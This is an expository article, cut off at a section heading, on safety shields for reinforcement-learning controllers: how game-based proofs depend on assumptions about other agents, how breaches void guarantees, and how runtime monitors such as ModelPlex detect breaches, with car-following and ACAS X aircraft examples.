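# Detecting when other agents break a safety shield's assumptions, and falling back safely

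## Game-derived shields and their assumptions

A safety shield is software that sits between a learning controller and the machine it drives. The shield lets through any action from which the machine can still stay safe and replaces every other action with a safe one. Researchers develop shields for machines such as cars, aircraft and mobile robots, which must stay clear of drivers, pilots and other robots that the shield does not control.

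Designers of such a shield often treat the situation as a game between the machine and an opponent that represents everybody else. They set limits on what the opponent may do, for example that it brakes no harder than 6 m/s², and work out from which states the machine can avoid a collision whatever the opponent does within those limits. The set of moves they allow the opponent is called the adversary model. Their proof covers every move in that set, however foolish or hostile, but does not cover moves outside it.

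Real drivers and pilots do not know the limits that the adversary model places on their behavior. When one of them exceeds those limits, the shield's assumptions are breached. A breach may not cause an accident (a car far ahead can brake too hard without harming anyone), but the shield's proof no longer applies. Designers have five main ways to deal with breaches. They can choose limits that no physical agent could exceed, check the limits during operation and switch to a fallback when one is broken, revise the limits as they observe the other agents, build controllers that keep part of their guarantee after a breach, or decide in advance which agent is to blame. Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether a machine can detect a breach in time, whether a safe fallback still exists at that moment, and which guarantees survive.

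### The learning agent, the shield and the game

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It looks for a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over many steps. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that an agent with no model of its environment has to try unsafe behaviour many times to learn that it is unsafe.

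*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a shield in one of two places in this loop. The shield either comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, or comes after the agent and replaces an unsafe choice. In both cases, the shield is meant to always enforce the safety rule and to interfere as little as possible.

A game-derived shield is computed in advance by solving a two-player safety game. In each round the environment picks what happens next, within the limits of a simplified model, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a strategy that wins against every choice the environment can make. It is usually smaller than the set of states that are safe right now. For example, a car heading at full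 speed towards a cliff edge one metre away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The shield therefore permits an action only if it keeps the play inside the winning region.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Solving the game, which has 602 states, yields a shield that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and there may be no outflow. The shield also opens the valve when the level falls to about 4 litres. Between these levels, the learner is free to save energy. These limits depend on the stated flow rates. If the inlet delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93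 litres could take the tank to 102.

### Two cars on a road

Two cars illustrate the same reasoning with another agent involved. A follower with a shield drives behind a leader without one, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The designers assume that the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s². If the leader starts to brake, the follower holds its speed for 0.5 s and then also brakes at 6 m/s².

Let v_f and v_l be the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ the time for which the follower holds its speed, b the follower's braking, and B the hardest braking the adversary model allows the leader. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/2b to stop. The follower thus covers v_f·ρ = 10 m before it brakes and v_f²/2b = 400/12 ≈ 33.3 m while it brakes, about 43.3 m in all. The leader covers v_l²/2B ≈ 33.3 m. The gap has to make up the difference:

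required gap = v_f·ρ + v_f²/2b − v_l²/2B = 10 + 33.3 − 33.3 = 10 m

Comparing the two stopping points is enough here because the follower is never slower than the leader, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped. If the follower braked harder than the leader, the cars could be closest before then, and the formula would need an extra check. At exactly 10 m the bumpers just touch, so a real design adds a margin.

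The shield checks the learner's proposed actions against this number. If the learner proposes to hold its speed at a gap of 12 m, the shield allows it, but at 9 m the shield brakes instead.

The test is based on an invariant, a condition that implies safety now and that the control strategy preserves at every step. For the two cars, the invariant is that the gap is positive and larger than v_f²/2b − v_l²/2B, which means the follower would stop behind the leader if it braked at once. The 10 m test checks whether this will still be true half a second from now if the leader brakes as hard as it can in the meantime. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a closely related pair of conditions for a neural network that controls a car's distance to the one ahead. The first is an invariant that leaves room for an emergency stop, and the second is a stricter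 inequality under which the network may hold the relative speed for another control period. That model contains only the relative acceleration of the two cars. Its emergency stop is a relative deceleration of B, which looks like a property of the following car's own brakes. But the car can only achieve it if the leader is not braking hard too, so the model also makes an assumption about the other driver.

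### Reading a guarantee aloud

A hybrid game can model systems such as cars, which move continuously while their controllers make decisions at separate moments. Players make discrete choices, and between those choices the state evolves by differential equations. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) gives the example of two robots, WALL-E and EVE. If WALL-E does not know how EVE is programmed or what she wants, his only safe assumption is that she might do anything she is physically capable of. The paper's logic, dGL, can be used to state and prove that a player of a hybrid game has a winning strategy.

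A typical guarantee has the form P → [α]Q. Here α is the game, P a condition on the starting state and Q the goal. For the two cars, with the equations of motion shortened to words and the invariant written as J, it looks like this:

```
J → [ ( ( a_f := * ; ?(−b ≤ a_f ≤ A) )^d ;
        a_l := * ; ?(−B ≤ a_l ≤ A) ;
        both cars move for at most ρ )* ] gap > 0
```

The star after `:=` means "any number at all", and the question mark introduces a test on the number just chosen. The raised d means that the protected player, here the follower, makes the choice inside the brackets. A is the maximum acceleration of either car, and the last star means that the round can repeat any number of times. The formula means that if the invariant holds at the start, the follower can choose its acceleration in every round so that the gap stays above zero, whatever acceleration between −B and A the leader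 chooses, however many rounds there are, and however long each round lasts, up to ρ.

The test `?(−B ≤ a_l ≤ A)` bounds the leader's acceleration. Without it, the leader could pick any deceleration, including an instant stop, and the formula would be false. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) similarly keeps the intruding aircraft's vertical acceleration between −c and c in its games.

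The usual proof of such a guarantee uses the invariant and has three steps, which *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) sets out for single-player systems. The starting condition must imply the invariant, one round must preserve it, and the invariant must imply the goal. The guarantee then holds for any number of rounds.

### What a breach does to the theorem

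In dGL, a player who fails a test loses at once. Platzer explains that a player can lose during the game by breaking its rules, and that the objective matters only for players who have followed them. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², its choice fails the test −6 ≤ a_l, so the leader loses and the follower wins.

On the road, the leader brakes harder than the theorem assumes and stops in 25 m instead of 33.3 m. A follower that started 10 m behind has 35 m to stop but needs 43.3 m, so it hits the leader about 2.1 s after the braking began, at a closing speed of about 7 m/s. The crash doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers leaders that brake at 6 m/s² or less.

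This follows from the semantics of dGL, which define the protected player's winning region for a test `?ψ` as all states where ψ is false or the goal already holds. The corresponding axiom in Platzer's overview is [?Q]P ↔ (Q → P), meaning that P holds after the test exactly if Q implies P. If Q is false, the implication is vacuously true, whatever P is. The guarantee is therefore conditional on Q and no longer ensures P once Q is breached.

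A game-derived shield still gives some protection until the opponent breaks an assumption. The opponent may end the repetition after any round, so the protected player must be safe after every round and cannot crash first in the hope that the opponent will break a rule later. This protection depends on the order of the tests in the model. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) models a single car whose controller picks an acceleration, after which a second player runs the physics for a time between T/2 and T. The lower limit stops the second player from freezing time by choosing ever shorter steps. If the game checked that limit before it checked safety, a controller could crash in the first half of the period and still win, because its opponent had not yet run the clock for T/2. The published model checks safety first, and the paper warns that carelessly designed theorems have trivial solutions.

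Alshiekh and colleagues build the same convention into the shield. They count a game state as safe if the safety rule still holds, or if the environment has behaved in a way that their model excludes. All the excluded cases go into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins. They reason that the system only has to work in environments that conform to the model, and the construction is correct on that understanding. But the shield permits any action that keeps the play in the winning region, and every action from the paradise state does. Taken literally, the construction stops filtering the learner's actions as soon as the environment departs from the model, which is when a designer would most want them filtered.

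Designers usually cannot drop the assumptions, because no strategy would then guarantee safety. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) observe in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that a first specification is often impossible to meet because its assumptions about the environment are incomplete. They compute an assumption that makes the specification possible to meet while restricting the environment as little as they can. For aircraft, the reason is physical. Cleaveland and colleagues note that nobody can prove that a plane can escape a strictly more manoeuvrable intruder.

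### The same effect in GR(1) specifications

Engineers who generate controllers automatically from written requirements meet the problem in a different notation. Many use GR(1), a class of specifications that require the system's guarantees to hold if the assumptions about its environment do. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include safety properties ("this never happens") and liveness properties ("this happens again and again"). In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) score the possible outcomes of this plain implication as follows, with 1 for outcomes that satisfy the specification and 0 for those that do not.

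| | Assumptions hold | Assumptions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees hold | 1 | 1 |
| Guarantees fail | 0 | 1 |

Once the assumptions fail, the system satisfies the implication whether or not it meets its guarantees. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a component that has to grant two kinds of request, but never both at the same time, on the assumption that the two never arrive together. If they do arrive together, even once, the implication allows the component to ignore every request from then on. A synthesis tool that also aims for a small circuit may well produce a component that does this.

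Standard GR(1) synthesis is slightly stricter than the bare implication. The system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, so it cannot violate a guarantee early on the grounds that the environment will violate an assumption later. Once the environment does violate a safety assumption, this protection also ends.

The controlled system may cause the breach itself. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) describe a robot that must repeatedly visit two opposite corners of a six-cell maze, which it shares with a moving obstacle. The specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners, so it cannot block the passage forever. An existing tool produced a strategy in which the robot drives into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there. The obstacle can then never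 meet the assumption, so the robot satisfies the specification without doing its task. Majumdar and colleagues require that the environment always remain able to fulfil its liveness assumptions. This prevents breaches that the robot provokes, but not those that occur when the obstacle stops in the passage of its own accord.

### Kinds of assumption

The most familiar assumptions are bounds on acceleration and braking, such as the 6 m/s² limit on the leader. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lets a leading car choose any acceleration within its available range, but lets the follower do so only when it is a safe distance behind.

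Other assumptions concern time. The same model assumes an upper bound on the reaction time of all vehicles. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016), which covers cars that exchange messages by radio, adds a maximum interval between messages and a maximum communication delay. Its theorem holds if both limits are known, along with the vehicles' maximum and minimum braking and the follower's maximum acceleration. A radio link slower than the stated delay breaks these assumptions, as does a driver who brakes harder than the stated maximum.

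Designers may also assume that someone will obey a rule or an instruction. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend, and the US aviation authority assumes that they will accelerate toward the advised climb rate at a quarter of gravity or more. Cleaveland and colleagues need this minimum because without it they could not bound the time the aircraft takes to reach that rate. The "other agent" that breaks an assumption can therefore be the protected aircraft's own pilot.

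In the two-car game, the required gap depends on the order of moves. The follower commits to an acceleration before it learns what the leader will do, and must keep it for up to 0.5 s. If it could see the leader brake and respond in the same instant, the term v_f·ρ would vanish and the required gap would fall from 10 m to zero. The aircraft models are more conservative because they let the intruder change its acceleration any number of times between two choices of the protected pilot.

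Finally, a proof makes assumptions about the number of agents and what the machine can observe about them. Bloem and colleagues describe a hypothetical flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the limit is exceeded, a controller that satisfies only the implication may stop serving planes altogether. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so it could not carry out a strategy that depends on seeing the acceleration. On the road, the two-car proof does not account for a third car. If one cuts in from the next lane at 20 m/s and leaves a gap of 5 m, the follower has less than the 10 m it needs, even though no car has braked.

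## Assuming bounds that no agent can exceed

The most direct way to prevent breaches is to assume limits so wide that no real agent can exceed them. The shield then needs no breach detector or fallback.

One argument for assuming bounds that no agent can exceed is that every detector takes time to react. A car following at 20 m/s travels 2 m in each tenth of a second it takes to notice that the leader is braking harder than assumed. False alarms are also a problem, because an unnecessary emergency stop endangers the car behind. Physical limits avoid both problems. They hold for an attentive driver, a drunk one and one who wants a crash, so the shield doesn't have to predict behaviour. Predictions based on earlier opponents are unreliable. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) points out that a robot that stays within its safety budget against the opponents it trained with may exceed it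 against a new one. The paper recommends training a robust safety filter first and then letting the robot learn its task within the filter's limits.

The machine's own power limits how wide the assumed bounds can be. *Differential Hybrid Games* (Platzer, 2015) describes an airship that has to avoid an obstacle. The wind blows at speed |v|, turbulence adds up to r in any direction, and the propeller can reach speed p. If r is greater than p, turbulence can overpower the propeller. If p is greater than |v| + r, the propeller can overpower both wind and turbulence. Between these extremes, the wind may carry the airship along, and its safety depends on clever steering and on learning about the obstacle early enough. With p = 3/4 and r = 1/2, any wind faster than 1/4 puts the airship in this middle range. Assuming a larger r to be safe therefore narrows the range of winds the airship can overpower,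 and once r exceeds p, no shield can guarantee that it avoids the obstacle.

### Aircraft that may manoeuvre

In their ACAS X games, Cleaveland and colleagues apply this approach to a real collision-avoidance system. ACAS X is meant to keep other aircraft out of a puck-shaped zone that extends 500 ft horizontally from the protected aircraft and 100 ft above and below it. It issues only vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more".

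Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, so they don't cover an intruder that climbs, descends or turns, perhaps because its own pilot is also trying to avoid the collision. Suppose, in round numbers, that a level intruder approaches head-on at the same height, closing at 800 ft/s, and that ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). At the acceleration that the aviation authority assumes, g/4, the protected aircraft reaches the advised rate after 3.1 s and is 100 ft above the intruder after about 5.6 s. Under the straight-line assumption, the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 4,900 ft away when the climb begins. But if the intruder also climbs, at g/8, it gains about 62 ft in that time, and the protected aircraft is only about 38 ft above it when the intruder comes within 500 ft.

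In the new games, the two sides choose in a fixed order. The opponent first picks any advisory that passes a test on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. The protected pilot picks a vertical acceleration no greater than a_max. The intruder then picks a vertical acceleration of up to c in either direction, and may keep changing it. The opponent picks the advisory so that the proof covers every advisory that passes the test. If the protected side picked it, the theorem would show only that at least one good advisory exists.

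The winning strategy is to accelerate at a_lo + c, where a_lo is the g/4 that pilots are already assumed to reach. Even if the intruder accelerates upward at c, the difference between the two accelerations is still a_lo, so the aircraft separate as fast as they would if the intruder flew in a straight line. In the example, accelerating at 3g/8 restores the 100 ft. The test for a safe advisory stays the same, but the protected aircraft must be able to accelerate harder, so a_max must be at least a_lo + c. After reaching the advised rate, it keeps accelerating at c because ACAS X does not track the intruder's acceleration.

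Cleaveland and colleagues prove this for three classes of model. The times are how long the theorem prover took to check each proof.

| Class of model | What the proof ensures | Straight-line intruder | Vertically manoeuvring intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-time | A single advisory keeps the aircraft apart forever | 18 s | 35 s |
| Bounded-time | An advisory keeps them apart for a time ε | 112 s | 319 s |
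| Multi-advisory | An advisory keeps them apart for a time ε, and another then exists that does so forever | 1,786 s | 1,404 s |

The infinite-time models are the most cautious and therefore the least practical. They only allow advisories that are safe forever, so the system has to issue strong ones early and often, and pilots may start to ignore them. The bounded-time models allow milder advisories but give no assurance after ε. If no safe advisory exists at that point, the opponent fails its test and the theorem holds vacuously. The multi-advisory models avoid this problem by allowing a mild advisory only if a sufficient one can follow it.

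The follow-up advisory may require the pilot to reverse direction, so the proof must bound the aircraft's height at that point from above as well as below. The pilot must therefore accelerate at a_lo + c or more, but at no more than a_up − c, where a_up is an upper limit that is usually g/2. Both are possible only if a_up > a_lo + 2c. This means c < g/8 with the usual values, and c < g/12 for the strengthened advisories, which call for an acceleration of g/3.

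Some aircraft can exceed these limits. An intruder that follows its own ACAS X advisory would accelerate at g/4 or more, which already breaks the assumption. This may well be harmless, since the intruder could be moving out of the way, but the theorem no longer applies. To allow for an intruder that accelerates at g/4, the model would have to let the protected aircraft accelerate at more than 3g/4. Cleaveland and colleagues intend c as a physical limit that the protected aircraft can look up from the intruder's type. That works only for types whose real limit is low enough, and never for an intruder strictly more manoeuvrable than the protected aircraft.

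A separate infinite-time model lets the intruder vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a maximum, but not turn around and chase the protected aircraft. None of the models lets the intruder manoeuvre vertically and horizontally at once. The wider adversary model is a real improvement on the straight-line one, but a detector would still have something to look for. (A protected pilot who disobeys the advisory is a different problem, which no value of c solves.)

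### What wider limits cost on the road

On the road, a follower can always stay safe behind a leader with stronger brakes by keeping a larger gap, because the worst the leader can do by braking is stop. In the two-car example, the follower needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the required gap is this distance minus the leader's stopping distance. The table shows how the gap grows with the leader's assumed braking limit. The last column gives the most cars per hour that a lane could carry at 20 m/s if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly this gap.

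| Assumed braking limit of the leader | Gap at 20 m/s | Gap at 30 m/s | Cars per hour at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 10.0 m | 15.0 m | 4,800 |
| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m | 33.8 m | 3,090 |
| 10 m/s² | 23.3 m | 45.0 m | 2,540 |
| Instant stop | 43.3 m | 90.0 m | 1,490 |

A car with ordinary tyres can brake at roughly 10 m/s² on dry asphalt, so the bound in the third row is close to its physical limit. Assuming this bound more than doubles the gap and almost halves the capacity of the lane. At 30 m/s the gap triples, because stopping distances grow with the square of the speed.

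Raising the leader's assumed maximum braking from 6 to 8 m/s² adds 8.3 m to the required gap, and going from 8 to 10 m/s² adds another 5 m. Covering every harder stop, including a leader that hits a concrete barrier, adds 20 m more. The required gap therefore never exceeds 43.3 m, and at that distance the follower needs no assumption about how hard the leader brakes.

A wide margin also absorbs errors that have nothing to do with braking. Suppose the follower's sensors measure the leader's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18 m/s. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 27 m, and the follower needs a gap of 16.3 m. A follower that relies on the 6 m/s² limit has a gap of only 10 m and crashes, while one that allows for 10 m/s² has 23.3 m and stops in time, although its proof doesn't cover sensor errors.

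But a wide gap can also lead to a different breach. A 5 m car fits into a gap of 23.3 m, and if it merges in the middle, it leaves about 9 m on either side, which is less than the 10 m the follower would need even under the mildest assumption. How often this would happen depends on the traffic, but widening one limit can make it more likely that an agent breaks another.

### Sets of probabilities

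Some shields assume limits on how likely another agent is to do something, rather than on what it can do, such as how hard it can brake. They use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Many of these shields treat the probabilities as known.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each probability with a range. Their shield keeps the chance of breaking the safety rule at or below a limit p, whatever values an adversary chooses within the ranges. It treats p as a budget. Before each step, it works out how much of the budget every possible next state would need, averages these amounts under the worst probabilities in the ranges, and permits the step only if the average is no more than what is left. They also prove that, under mild assumptions,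 the shield permits every policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the ranges.

One of their tests uses the game Pacman, in which a ghost heads for the player with probability 0.4 and otherwise moves at random. The shield's designer has to estimate this probability from samples. If the ghost heads for the player in 4 of 10 samples, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.74, but with 400 of 1,000 it runs from 0.37 to 0.43. All of the shield's intervals have to be right at once, so each has to be somewhat wider than this. The safety guarantee then holds with the same confidence that all the intervals are right, which was 95% in the tests.

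The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action in six small environments. A shield built on single best estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were few or moderate. The robust shields met that level but earned less when samples were few. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge. In one variant of Pacman, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the required level. The safety rates come from 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds, so they are more a check on the theorem than a precise measurement. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of range for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

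In this approach, caution lowers the reward, and more data reduces that loss. But the data only describe how the other agent behaved at the time of collection. If a ghost later chases with probability 0.9, which is outside the ranges, the 95% confidence does not apply to it. Samples also cannot rule out a move that nobody has seen. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which moves are possible or that every possible move has at least some minimum probability. The second assumption fits road traffic poorly, because the dangerous moves are often the rarest ones.

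### Filters trained against a learned opponent

For machines with many moving parts, designers cannot solve the safety game exactly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, train a neural network to play the opponent instead. They begin with the exact game:

V(x) = min { g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here x is the current state and g(x) is its margin from failure. The machine picks a control u, the opponent sees it and picks a disturbance d within a stated limit, and f gives the next state. V(x) is the worst-case margin that the machine can still ensure from x, so the winning region is the set of states where V is zero or more. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the worst-case margin from falling too fast. With the exact V, the filter guarantees safety from any state in the winning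 region against every disturbance within the limit.

A learned V gives a weaker guarantee. Oh and colleagues prove that their neural filter is robust to opponents close to the one it trained against, provided that none of these nearby opponents is better than the training opponent. A very different opponent within the same limit could still find a weakness, and they suggest verifying the filter separately after training.

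In a simulated test of a new safety filter, an opponent pushed a four-legged robot's body with up to 50 N from any direction. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with the new filter, 38% with a more conventional filter, and 16% with no filter. The conventional filter does nothing until the last moment and then switches to a safe controller. It switched back and forth so often that the robot made little progress, while the new filter made smaller changes and let the robot keep walking. Both filters had learned from training against an opponent, so the difference between 100% and 38% reflects how they intervene, not how wide their limits are. The pushes in the test also stayed within the 50 N limit used in training, so the results apply only within that limit and don't show what would happen with a push of 60 N.

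The same work suggests that some of the restrictiveness of worst-case design is avoidable. On a simple pendulum, whose exact winning region is known, the neural filter recovered nearly all of that region, while a valid hand-derived filter covered much less. When a robust shield is too restrictive, the cause may be a crude calculation rather than overly wide assumed bounds.

### Where the limits come from

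None of these proofs shows whether the limit itself is right. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the limit on disturbances as part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that even when a system trains against a learned opponent, the designer still sets the limits on the opponent's moves. Its method derives those limits from data, which replaces the designer's guess with the assumption that the data are representative.

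*LEAP-CBF* (2026) assumes a limit on the opponent's total effort over time, rather than on each disturbance. The filter estimates the least effort the opponent would need to cause a failure from the current state and keeps this above the effort the opponent has left. A single violent gust can then be within the limit even if it would have broken a cap on each moment, while a long series of moderate gusts can use up the total. If the opponent exceeds the total, the guarantee ends, just as it does when a disturbance exceeds a cap.

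Physical limits are the most convincing bounds because they do not depend on habits or past data, but each applies to a particular type of agent. The leader's braking limit of 10 m/s² is reasonable for an ordinary car but wrong for a racing car. It is also irrelevant to a cyclist who swerves into the lane or a load that falls off a truck. The designer would have to add each of these to the game as a separate player with its own moves, and raising the braking limit does not help with types of agent that nobody thought of.

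Sensors create a similar gap. The aircraft games assume that ACAS X knows the intruder's position and velocity, so they do not cover an aircraft that it fails to detect. On the road, a pedestrian may be standing behind a parked van. A designer could treat this as another worst case and assume that somebody is about to step out from behind every van. To be able to stop within 10 m, with the same half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car would have to pass each van at no more than about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). It would have to slow from 72 km/h at every van, although almost none would have anyone behind them.

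## Checking assumptions at run time and handing over to a fallback

Designers can avoid planning for the hardest possible braking by assuming a milder limit and checking at run time whether the leader stays within it. In the two-car example, the follower can then keep a gap of 10 m instead of 23.3 m. If the leader brakes harder than 6 m/s², a monitor reports the breach and a fallback takes over.

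A monitor can also catch events that nobody listed in advance. If the lead car hits a concrete barrier or another car cuts in from the next lane, the measured gap or speed changes in a way that doesn't fit the model. The designers therefore don't have to add a separate player to the game for each event.

The drawback is the delay before a monitor reacts, which may leave the follower too close for any fallback to help.

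### A trusted controller in reserve

The idea of keeping a trusted controller in reserve comes from control engineering. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a machine has two controllers. One performs well but is too complicated to verify, and the other is simple and reliable. A switch normally uses the complicated controller and changes to the simple one when something goes wrong. Engineers only have to verify the simple controller and the switching rule, so the complicated controller can be an unverified learning agent.

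In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out that Simplex reacts to timing faults and to commands that break the controller's specification, but otherwise assumes that the real system complies with its model. If the leader brakes harder than the model allows, the follower's commands still meet the specification, so a Simplex-style switch does not hand over to the fallback. Their method, also called ModelPlex, checks both the controller and its environment.

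### Three monitors

ModelPlex starts from a model already proved safe. In each control cycle of the model, the controller picks a command and the physics then run for at most a time ε. The cycle can repeat any number of times. ModelPlex can derive three monitors from this model.

| Monitor | What it checks | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the verified controller could have chosen this command | Before the command takes effect |
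| Model monitor | Whether the model could have produced the change since the last measurement | At the start of the next cycle |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the invariant will still hold at the end of the cycle, even if the physics deviate from the model by a stated amount | Before the command takes effect |

If any of them fails, a fail-safe command replaces the controller's own.

Mitsch and Platzer demonstrate the controller and model monitors on a simulated water tank with a maximum level of 1 and a control cycle of 2 s. At 4 s, the controller commands more inflow than the model allows, so the controller monitor rejects the command and the fallback drains the tank. Between 12 s and 14 s, an unmodelled disturbance adds 1/20 to the flow. The controller monitor accepts the controller's command, but at 14 s the model monitor detects that the level doesn't match the model. By then the disturbance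 has raised the level by only 0.1, so the fallback can still prevent an overflow. A much larger disturbance could have overfilled the tank before the check.

An alarm that monitors the safety property itself, for example that the cars have not collided, would come too late. An alarm that goes off when the invariant fails is also too late, because the proof shows that the controller preserves the invariant, not that it can restore it.

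The controller monitor does not help with breaches by other agents. It can discard the follower's command before it takes effect, but it cannot stop the leader from braking. The model monitor detects that braking up to one cycle after it begins. The prediction monitor acts in advance, but only covers deviations that the designers have allowed for.

In the two-car example, suppose the prediction monitor allows for a leader that brakes at up to 8 m/s² during one cycle of 0.5 s. By the end of the cycle, the leader has travelled 9 m and slowed to 16 m/s, and it needs another 21.3 m to stop at 6 m/s². A follower that has held its speed has travelled 10 m and needs another 33.3 m to stop at the same rate. The invariant therefore holds if the gap was at least 10 + 33.3 − 9 − 21.3 = 13 m at the start. This adds 3 m to the original 10 m, whereas allowing for 8 m/s² during the whole manoeuvre adds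 8.3 m. However, the extra 3 m covers only one cycle. If the leader keeps braking at 8 m/s² until it stops, a follower that started 13 m behind still hits it.

### From a model to an arithmetic test

ModelPlex derives the model monitor from the condition ⟨α⟩Υ⁺. In the logic for systems without an opponent, [α]P means that P holds after every run of the model α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run. Υ⁺ is a list of equations, one for each variable the model can change. In each equation, the variable's value at the end of the run equals the value the sensors have just measured, which is written with a plus sign.

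⟨α⟩Υ⁺ thus means that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the new one. If such a run exists, the safety proof covers the change, because the proof covers every run. Mitsch and Platzer repeat this argument for each measurement to prove that the system is safe at every measurement for as long as the monitor keeps passing.

An onboard computer cannot easily evaluate the condition as it stands, because it contains free choices, repetition and differential equations. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X therefore rewrites it before the car drives:

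1. It drops the repetition and considers one control cycle at a time.
2. It turns each free choice, such as `a := *`, into "there is a number a".
3. It adds each test to the formula as a condition.
4. It replaces each differential equation with its solution at some moment within the cycle.
5. It fills in the unknown numbers where the measurements determine them and removes any others with an algebraic method called quantifier elimination.

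The remaining formula contains only arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". It implies the original condition but may be stricter, so the monitor can raise false alarms but cannot pass a change that the model rules out. Quantifier elimination can be extremely slow, but it runs only once, in advance. During the drive, the computer plugs the measured numbers into the formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. To allow for rounding errors, it calculates with intervals that are sure to contain the true values.

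### A monitor for the leading car

Let x and v be the leader's position and speed at the last measurement, and x⁺ and v⁺ their values one period ε later. The model of the leader is:

```
a := * ; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) ; t := 0 ;
{ x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε }
```

After the first three steps, the condition requires a number a between −B and A for which this motion leads from x and v to x⁺ and v⁺. Solving the differential equations for a time ε gives:

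v⁺ = v + aε
x⁺ = x + vε + aε²/2

The speed equation leaves only one possible value for the acceleration, a = (v⁺ − v)/ε. Substituting it into the limits on a and into the position equation gives the monitor:

v − Bε ≤ v⁺ ≤ v + Aε
x⁺ = x + ε(v + v⁺)/2

The first line is the speed test. The second line, the position test, requires the leader to have travelled at the average of its two measured speeds. (A leader that comes to a halt during the period needs a separate case, because cars in the model do not roll backwards.)

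With ε = 0.5 s, B = 6 m/s² and A = 3 m/s², a leader that was driving at 20 m/s must now be driving at between 17 and 21.5 m/s. A leader that has braked at 8 m/s² has slowed to 16 m/s and fails the speed test, but it passes the position test because it has travelled exactly the required 9 m. A car that cuts in at 20 m/s passes the speed test but fails the position test, because the measured position of the car ahead suddenly jumps back by several metres.

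The position test is too strict for real drivers, who don't keep their acceleration constant for half a second. If a leader brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.25 s and then coasts, it ends up at 18.5 m/s after travelling 9.44 m. The position test requires 9.63 m and reports a breach, although the leader never exceeded its limit. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a constant disturbance can produce a change, so can a fluctuating one. They also state the reverse, which holds for the level in a water tank, where only the average flow matters, but not for a car's position, which also depends on when the car brakes during the period. A monitor based on constant acceleration is therefore safe but oversensitive.

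A better position test allows any movement that stays within the limits:

|x⁺ − x − ε(v + v⁺)/2| ≤ (v⁺ − v + Bε)(v + Aε − v⁺) / 2(A + B)

The two extremes come from a leader that brakes as hard as allowed and then accelerates as hard as allowed, and from one that does the opposite. For the coasting leader, the test allows a deviation of 0.25 m, and the actual deviation is 0.19 m. This wider test is valid only if the safety proof also covers fluctuating acceleration. Here it does, because the point where the leader would stop if it braked at B never moves backward while a is at least −B. That point is x + v²/2B, and it moves at the rate v(1 + a/B).

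Even this monitor misses some breaches. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² for a tenth of a second and then coasts, it reaches a speed and position that it could also have reached without breaking the assumption. The proof still holds, because it depends only on the leader's position and speed. The monitor also flags some harmless breaches, such as when the leader accelerates at more than A and pulls away from the follower.

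Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, reduce such false alarms by checking only the quantities that the safety proof relies on. For the follower, this would mainly mean checking that the leader's stopping point has not moved back. In their example, two aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder straight and the protected aircraft either straight or in a circle. While the protected aircraft circles, the monitor checks that one combination of relative position and heading stays constant, rather than comparing the intruder's whole path with the model. The paper mainly addresses sensor noise, which requires tolerances in all these tests and can delay detection.

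### What the fallback can recover

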